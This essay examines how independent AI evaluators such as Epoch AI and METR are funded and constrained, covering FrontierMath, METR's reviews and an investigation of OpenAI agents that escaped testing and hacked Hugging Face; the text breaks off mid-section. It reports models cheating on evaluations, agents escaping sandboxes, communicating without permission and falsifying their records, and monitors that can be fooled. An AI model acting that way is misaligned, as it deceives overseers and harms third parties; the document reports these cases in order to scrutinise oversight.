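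Backchecks are better suited to AI than to factories in one respect, though, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. A plant's emissions could change in the ten days that typically passed between an audit and a repeat visit. With a saved model, a second assessor could run the same tests months later and attribute any difference to chance or to the first assessor's work. The developer would have to grant access twice, and the result would apply only to the saved version. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

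Several proposals for AI borrow from these older fields, including an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Most of the remedies assume that the company has to submit to an assessment, but an AI developer that was assigned an assessor it didn't want for a voluntary test could cancel the test. Even in Gujarat, where a court required the audits and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a typical year. The researchers suspected that in the ordinary system the dirtiest plants were among the most likely not to file.

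## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by a company it measured

The older trades mostly show how payment affects an assessor's judgement. A developer that pays for AI testing may also gain control of the test material, which could distort a result even if the assessor is scrupulous. OpenAI gained such control over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models by the share each one solves. Like an exam, it is much less useful if one candidate has seen the questions and answers beforehand.

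### How the funding became public

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies how AI is likely to develop, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for it. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models could not learn them from the internet. No model at the time solved more than about 2% of them.

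On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a new model, o3, which scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch had signed an agreement not to reveal the funding until o3's announcement. The new line didn't mention money or that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions. These details came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor who writes as meemi complained on the forum LessWrong.

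Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them all.
- OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50. For those it would get the problems but not the solutions.
- Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. It needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.
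- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose publicly that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

OpenAI also agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

For six weeks, OpenAI prevented Epoch from saying who had paid for the test, though it could not stop Epoch from publishing a bad result. Epoch had approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, and has not said how much OpenAI paid.

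The held-out set was meant to be the main safeguard. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, at first wrote as if it already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, corrected this on 19 January, according to a summary by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. Epoch was still developing the set, and Glazer said Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had tested o3 on the set. So nobody outside OpenAI had checked the 25% score when the company announced it.

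These arrangements may have inflated o3's score. They also misled some of the people who wrote the problems and made the score harder to believe, even if it was accurate.

### Whether OpenAI's access inflated the score

The most obvious way to inflate a benchmark score is to train the model on the answers, which is called contamination. A developer can also run the benchmark on many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best. This fits the model to the problems without training on them, so a promise not to train on the data doesn't clearly rule it out.

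OpenAI denied doing either. Nat McAleese, who worked there, said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. meemi had earlier passed on a rumour that OpenAI was using the problems to check its models during development, but withdrew it after this statement. meemi also thought the timing supported OpenAI, since work on the problems had started only around September. Glazer believed the score too. But the denial relies on OpenAI's own account of its internal work, and outside testing is supposed to make it unnecessary to rely on such accounts.

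Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after the model's release. The model scored about 10%, whereas OpenAI had reported over 25% in December. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the gap as a reason to scrutinise benchmarks closely. But the gap is weak evidence of cheating, because the released model used less computing power than the version OpenAI had tested in December, and Candid.Technology reported that Epoch had also used an updated set of problems. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let the model do a great deal of computation on each problem. BusinessGhana, a news site, pointed out that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure.

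Gaps like this also appear where the developer has no special access. Anthropic claimed 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to settings. Such cases seem to be exceptions, as most of the GPQA scores developers reported closely matched Epoch AI's measurements.

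Anyone can rerun GPQA, because its questions are public, but in December 2024 OpenAI could run FrontierMath privately, choose the settings and announce the result before outsiders could use the model. Even repeating a test can raise the reported score if the runs are combined. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the 48 hardest problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run and eight different problems (17%) across the two. A developer with its own copy of a test can try many settings and publish the best score, which has much the same effect as auditor shopping but doesn't require a second auditor.

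#### What the held-out problems show

Held-out problems offer a more direct check for contamination. If OpenAI's access helped its models, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on equally hard problems whose solutions it lacks. Glazer said that Epoch was choosing the held-out problems at random from a larger batch, which should make the two groups about equally hard. Montti of Search Engine Journal quoted him promising that o3 would face them with "zero prior exposure" and that the test would be "airtight". The contract terms were less strict, because OpenAI was to receive the text of the 50 problems and could in principle have had its own mathematicians solve them. Epoch does not appear to have published a score for o3 on the held-out problems alone.

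Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate results for the OpenAI model on the main part of the benchmark (Tiers 1–3) and on Tier 4, the harder set that OpenAI commissioned later.

| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

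In Tiers 1–3, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had solutions to than on the held-out problems, and in Tier 4 it did worse. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring, but the held-out sets are small. For Tiers 1–3, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the others. If access had raised the score by 10 points, this comparison would probably not have detected it.

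Anthropic, which had no access to the problems, has since overtaken OpenAI on the benchmark. In June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The benchmark therefore doesn't seem to be rigged in its funder's favour, but OpenAI's access to the problems may still have inflated o3's score in 2024.

Those scores come from a second version of the benchmark, which Epoch released after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Keeping the problems private protects them from contamination, but it probably also made the mistakes harder for outsiders to find. A model that had memorised a wrong solution would tend to repeat it, so if OpenAI's models gave the old wrong answers more often than other companies' models did, that would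 be a strong sign of contamination.

OpenAI probably did not train o3 on FrontierMath, but the available evidence is too limited to rule out a smaller advantage, such as a better choice of settings.

### What the mathematicians knew

To keep the problems from the AI industry, the people who wrote them for Epoch signed non-disclosure agreements and, according to meemi, were told not to discuss the problems by email or work on them in shared online editors. In meemi's view, most of them believed that only Epoch would ever run the benchmark. A leading AI company had a copy of the problems during this time.

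OpenAI was only partly responsible for this. The contract kept Epoch from naming OpenAI, but not from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that Epoch had made the mistake of disclosing the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. Besiroglu also said that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal.

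Some contributors would have refused the work if they had known. A mathematician who worries about the speed of AI progress might gladly help the public measure it, but not want to give a developer a tool for improving its models. meemi adds that many people accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would ask of OpenAI. Nobody seems to have counted how many contributors knew, or how many would have declined. Those who didn't know were misled whether or not o3's score was accurate, and no later test of the model can make up for that. Misleading them could also hurt Epoch, which needs experts to write its next benchmark.

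### The loss of trust

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry and longtime sceptic of OpenAI, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview with Fortune. He also said that nobody should take OpenAI seriously unless it explained its business arrangements with Epoch and how it had used the data (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*). *Thinking Machines* (2025), a more neutral survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, calls the o3 result "somewhat controversial" because of the funding and access. Epoch AI conceded in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath scores.

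If the o3 score was honest, the late disclosure hurt OpenAI too, because it had to defend a striking result on a test backed by a respected name instead of building on it. If Epoch had named its funder in November, readers would have known of the conflict of interest before they saw the score. Instead, they learned of it afterwards and in stages, which gave them reason to wonder what else they had not been told.

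### What disclosure cures and what it leaves

Epoch has changed its practice a good deal. In January 2025 it promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and in June it promised not to release a benchmark without naming the funders. It also promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them. Its report on GPT-5.4 stated how many problems and solutions OpenAI had, directly above the scores on each part. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) now also states, alongside the data, that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

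Epoch is also more open about its other income, and its *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Those with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022. About 96% of that came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch therefore depends heavily on a single foundation and much less on developers.

Epoch still works for the companies whose models it tests. It lists OpenAI as a client or partner on two projects in 2026, the audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a newer set of unsolved problems. It also lists Google DeepMind and xAI for model evaluations, and Anthropic for a small pilot in 2024. The list doesn't include payment amounts, so readers can't tell whether any of this work matters to Epoch's budget. Epoch says that before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It also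 invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. That gives it some financial interest in the industry's success, though not obviously in one developer scoring higher than another.

Disclosure deals fairly well with the harm to contributors, who can now decline before they write anything. It also helps readers, who can treat OpenAI's scores with more caution than its rivals'. But they have to guess how much more, and disclosure does not show whether OpenAI has practised on the problems. OpenAI still owns FrontierMath and, unlike its competitors, can run most of it privately at any time. The accountants' code does not list disclosure alone as a remedy. Epoch's held-out problems are a real safeguard, and a stronger one in Tier 4, where OpenAI has not seen the 20 held-out problems at all. Epoch's promise to own future benchmarks would remove the cause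 of the threat.

A test of a Google system shows that a developer can be a client without controlling the test. Epoch lists its 2026 evaluation of Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for helping with research mathematics, among its work for Google DeepMind. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's workings during the test. Google had no chance to practise on the problems, though it may still have had some influence as a client. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, but its score isn't directly comparable with others because it worked without the usual limits on computation.

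Some of Epoch's newer tests have no answers for a funder to see. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a form that the proof-checking language Lean can verify. The problems are public, so a developer could still work on them privately before the official test. But its rivals could do the same, and who paid for the benchmark would not affect whether a proof is correct.

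## METR: an assessor that refuses developers' money but needs their permission

The trouble over FrontierMath began with a contract that OpenAI paid for. METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, takes no money from AI companies and so avoids such contracts. But it needs their permission to test a model before release, read internal documents and, often, publish its findings. Its dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers are therefore a good test of how much independence an assessor gains by refusing payment.

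### Where METR's money comes from

METR started as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. It relies mainly on donations. The supporters it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The list of supporters gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether METR depends on one donor as heavily as Epoch does on Coefficient Giving.

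According to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. Employees therefore can't get around the rule by asking a charitable fund to give the money instead. METR was previously open to gifts from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. If Transluce had followed the present rule, it would have had to turn down 38% of its 2025 revenue. The rule mentions only employees, so a former employee who still owns a large block of shares could presumably give.

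METR states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it does not charge for its evaluations. Apollo Research instead argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation.

Developers do give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge customers for using a model. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens for testing a developer's own model are hardly a gift, because the developer is only supplying the thing under test. Tokens for other work are closer to a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to pay for them.

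METR also competes with developers for staff. METR's *Careers* offers base salaries competitive with those of the top AI labs, which makes a developer's job offer less tempting. These salaries make METR expensive to run, and its donors want results for their money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, lists "unprecedented access" to models and information near the top of METR's achievements. METR refuses developers' money, but if a leading developer shut it out, it might lose donations as well as a research subject.

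METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. METR has also published principles for working with developers on projects whose findings the public may use to judge the dangers of AI.

### OpenAI's right to approve the text

METR lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and produced twelve of them in partnership with developers. The three it produced without any company's involvement all cover models that anyone could download and run, made by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR worked with the developer on every report about an OpenAI or Anthropic model. It sometimes tests a company's models after release without asking, but those results come too late to affect the decision to release them.

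For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR got the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", neither of which an ordinary customer could get. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), reviewing the chain of thought with another AI system exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR used the checklist answers to confirm that its measurements were not misleading.

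In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Lucas Sato, a member of METR's staff, later listed on the forum LessWrong what METR had taken out. Sato named three kinds of material:

- further details and exact wording of the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August.

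Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. That may well be right, but readers have to trust METR on this. The extracts in particular could have helped another researcher check whether METR had interpreted the model's reasoning correctly.

OpenAI had the same right of approval over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to a note published with the results (METR, 2026), they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR did not change those conclusions after the review. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from sharing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" or as accountability the public could rely on. It had given a similar warning about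 its first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, calling them informal pilots rather than audits.

OpenAI describes its check on outside assessors' detailed reports a little differently, as a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Accuracy is broader than confidentiality, because a company that thinks an assessor has exaggerated a risk can call that an inaccuracy. It's also odd to involve the communications team, whose usual job includes protecting the company's image, if the only purpose is to catch leaked secrets. There is no sign that OpenAI used its power to soften either report, but only the informal understanding ruled that out.

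METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was not flattering. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would take) that it completes with a 50% success rate. The model repeatedly cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded the attempts that involved cheating. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

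Although its own measurement had failed, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

METR also counted it as a good sign that OpenAI had detected troubling behaviour by the model and reported it to METR. This is reasonable, since a company that finds and reports small problems is more likely to notice a large one. But it also means that a developer can get a better assessment by being open with METR, which has its own reasons to reward openness. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they could have learned to hide their misbehaviour. Finding out whether they had would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a test before release does not normally provide.

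### Reviewing Anthropic's case for itself

Anthropic has given METR a different job, which is to review Anthropic's reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared the complete and redacted versions of the report, some test data and an internal team's draft critique. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

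Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR had to consider how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons held up, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest in openness, and whether any redacted text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found that the redactions were small and that Anthropic had marked each one in the text. They covered topics such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ between generations.

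METR judged the redactions justified, but it recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted passages explaining how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Opus 4 and the models before and after it. METR's own view of the risk depended on this information. Anthropic added some of the detail to the public version. This kind of review is valuable to readers because an outsider who has seen the confidential text can tell them whether anything important is missing.

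#### How much METR took on trust

METR found it harder to confirm what Anthropic told it. It asked Anthropic to respond to a checklist of ten assumptions, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. Anthropic completed it, but METR could not publish the answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

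METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen these answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

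The checklist did expose one important mistake. If developers penalise a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out of its chain of thought, which then becomes a poor guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

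METR corrected the record by asking a good question, even though it had no power to search Anthropic's files. But Anthropic did the search itself and reported the result against its own interest. The same procedure would probably fail with a developer trying to game the review, since that developer could repeat its first answer.

Anthropic also fixed many of the weaknesses METR pointed out during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The corrections improved Anthropic's report, but they also meant the public saw a milder review than the report's first draft deserved.

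METR handled this better in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It published one review of the report as received and another of a revised version, and recommended that readers use the first. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognise when Anthropic was testing its behaviour, which would weaken the results. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

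#### A survey that miscounted an answer

METR's most critical review, in May 2026, covered another of Anthropic's arguments about Opus 4.6. This was that the model was not close to automating research and development, and so posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe that way. Most of the tests meant to measure this had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to Anthropic's report, no participant believed that the model met this threshold.

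METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at that statement. Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic went back to those five and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

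The follow-up could bias the survey even without any pressure. Some employees who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the threshold, but Anthropic asked only the other group to reconsider, so any corrections were likely to make the results more reassuring. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The answer options were a bigger problem. The most reassuring one was "unlikely within 3 months", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, the results would have been the same as if they had all thought it was zero.

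METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to support the report's conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. It again published two reviews and recommended the harsher original. A lenient assessor could truthfully have written only that it agreed with Anthropic.

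METR reports that while the two sides were still piloting the process, Anthropic had a general power to veto publication of either review, as well as a right to redact sensitive information. Anthropic did not use either power. METR says that in future such reviews it wants the developer to have only the right to redact. Unlike the informal understanding with OpenAI, the arrangement had a partial safeguard, because METR could tell the public throughout that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had vetoed publication, readers who knew of the review would have suspected a bad result.

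METR's agreement was limited in scope, however. It did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons or closely examine Anthropic's claim that automation of AI research would serve as an early warning for other fields. METR said it lacked expertise in some of those fields.

### Four companies and one public report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which reduced METR's dependence on any single developer. METR studied the most capable models each company was using internally in February and March, whether or not customers could also use them. It examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

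METR first negotiated agreements with the companies, with help from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). The companies gave METR access to the models and to non-public information about their abilities, behaviour and safeguards. METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public version. They did not have editorial control over METR's conclusions.

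This power is weaker than a veto, but it lets a company approve the evidence that makes it look careful and withhold the rest. METR can still reach a worrying conclusion, but may have to publish it without the facts that would convince a sceptical reader.

Companies could also leave the exercise without announcing it publicly. As with a blocked report, readers can't tell a company that withdrew after seeing bad results from one that never took part. Joining therefore carries little risk for a developer, which probably made it easier to recruit four rivals. But the public report can make the industry look better than it is, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to withdraw. METR would have avoided this problem if it had named every company that signed up at the start.

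The published findings were somewhat unfavourable to the companies. According to METR, the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It also found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be fooled.

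The reassuring half of this depends heavily on inside information. METR thought monitoring was likely to work because the best models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. That would not hold if a company had a secret model that could reason at length without writing it out, and only the companies could tell METR how their models were built. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. If one of those statements was wrong, METR might have had no way to find out.

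METR has admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls. This is more serious than the ties and incentives usually raised in arguments about independence, which make an assessor look less independent, because METR acknowledged an effect on the judgement itself. The effect is also hard for outsiders to measure. Another team with the same access could repeat METR's tests, but it couldn't work out how METR would have described the results if it hadn't needed the companies to invite it back.

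### Ties to the people under assessment

Many of the people who can assess advanced AI know the people who build it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a disclosure in which METR acknowledged that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR was also working from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally count as conflicted, and that METR would probably have to step aside if accountants' rules applied to it.

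METR's policy allows it to disclose conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. Its candour gives readers a reason to trust it, but they can't tell from a general statement about "some staff" whether the person who wrote a particular assessment is close to someone at the company. A firm with thousands of staff can usually find an auditor with no friends at the client, but METR lists about two dozen technical staff besides its leadership, and many of them need the kind of knowledge that people pick up by working near AI developers.

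Confidentiality also limits what METR's staff can say. METR sorts information into six levels and refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", which only the people involved can link to a developer. It tells staff not to base comments about developers on non-public information. Outside official communication, they should also avoid sweeping comparisons, such as saying that one company has nothing close to a given capability. METR's list of slips includes confirming that it lacks access to something, because that can also reveal information.

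Developers have good reason to ask for such care. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either. But the rules also mean that the outsiders who know most about the developers are among the least free to talk about them. A METR researcher who learned something alarming about a developer could raise it inside METR, but METR could publish it only within the terms of its agreements.

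### Whether METR can be a check on anyone

Critics became more vocal in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Bak-Coleman thinks it borrows from nuclear safety, which uses resident inspectors.

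Gyges thinks the comparison with banks is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. In Gyges's view, METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to check it. Most importantly, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. A bank can't remove a supervisor it dislikes, because the supervisor's right to be there comes from the state. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access, METR could complain publicly but couldn't force Anthropic to restore it.

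METR largely agrees that it lacks authority, as its own warnings about formal oversight show, but it defends its work on the grounds that imperfect access produces findings nobody else could publish. It argues that the depth of access behind the Frontier Risk Report let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. If METR had insisted on the powers of a bank supervisor, it would have had none of that access, and Anthropic's miscounted survey answer might never have come to light.

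This defence is convincing as far as METR's published findings go. METR found that one model cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same way, and that the evidence for an Anthropic safety argument did not support it. Neither finding helped the company concerned, which could have blocked at least part of the report. But these are only the reports that were published, and they cover only developers that chose to cooperate. They can't show how well METR's arrangements would work if a developer had something really damaging to hide, which is when the public would most need an assessor.

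Developers have since given METR more access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees' and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. METR staff had already spent three weeks inside Anthropic's monitoring systems that spring, and one of them did the same at OpenAI in the autumn with a colleague from another research organisation. Both visits exposed vulnerabilities that METR could not have found from outside.

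Anthropic's definition of independence requires an evaluator not to depend on the company financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition fairly well, apart from the tokens. It's hard to see how it meets the operational one while its staff use Anthropic's computers and desks and study models that Anthropic can withdraw at any time.

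## The outside investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until about a week later. It then asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, to investigate how the agents had behaved.

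This investigation is the closest thing so far to a test of how well METR's arrangements hold up when a developer has a serious failure to explain. METR's earlier work left that question open.

### What the two sides agreed

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the findings on 26 August and described the terms in unusual detail:

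- Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR.
- They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. The original plan was two days.
- They took no fee, in line with METR's usual policy, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.
- They could answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration between 26 June and 13 July.
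- They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.
- OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and the messages the agents had sent one another. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.
- They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
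- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms.

The investigators also could not run the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may well have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing what made the model misbehave by putting it back in a similar situation and changing one thing at a time.

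Press accounts usually give the period as 7–13 July. The formal window was longer, but those dates are roughly accurate because the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

### How scope shaped the findings

Six of the seven questions resemble ones that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

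This finding is useful, but the investigators were not allowed to study how OpenAI's training had produced agents so willing to cheat, which was the cause for which OpenAI was most responsible. They could examine the test, for which the outside researchers who built it were partly responsible. Readers who saw only the investigators' findings could easily blame the test too much.

OpenAI also chose the start and end dates of the window. It said it started the window on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and ended it on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The investigators' transcripts and Hugging Face's own account both support the end date. Checking the start date was outside the investigation's scope.

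These dates make sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out events that OpenAI had made public. It had said that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and that they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not look into either, or into whether the agents had used the same channel to attack anyone else. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the events it disclosed.

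### What the extra four days changed

The investigators wrote a new draft after each visit, so their timeline shows how much a short deadline can limit what investigators are able to conclude. On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, they began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They received the full record of the agents' messages late on the last day, and told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions.

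By their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. To estimate how much was missing, they sampled 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

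OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and shared almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had picked the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which could miss anything OpenAI hadn't thought to look for. This time it included any agent that had used the main message channel during the incident. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

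If OpenAI had held the investigators to two days, they would have had to base their report on less than a third of the relevant activity. They would also have missed an important finding that they made only on the third visit, that some agents had succeeded in falsifying small parts of their own records.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but the decision was OpenAI's alone. On 3 August they had proposed a broader set of data, and OpenAI declined because the data would take too long to assemble. Eleven days later, it agreed to provide most of what they requested in a similar proposal. Investigators with a right to the data would not have had to wait for OpenAI to change its mind.

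The tracing exercise is a clever check that other assessors could copy. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so comparing them would not reveal anything missing from both. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

### Analysing the records with OpenAI's own model

Three investigators spent six days on 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens and would each have taken a person weeks to read. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages. But about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

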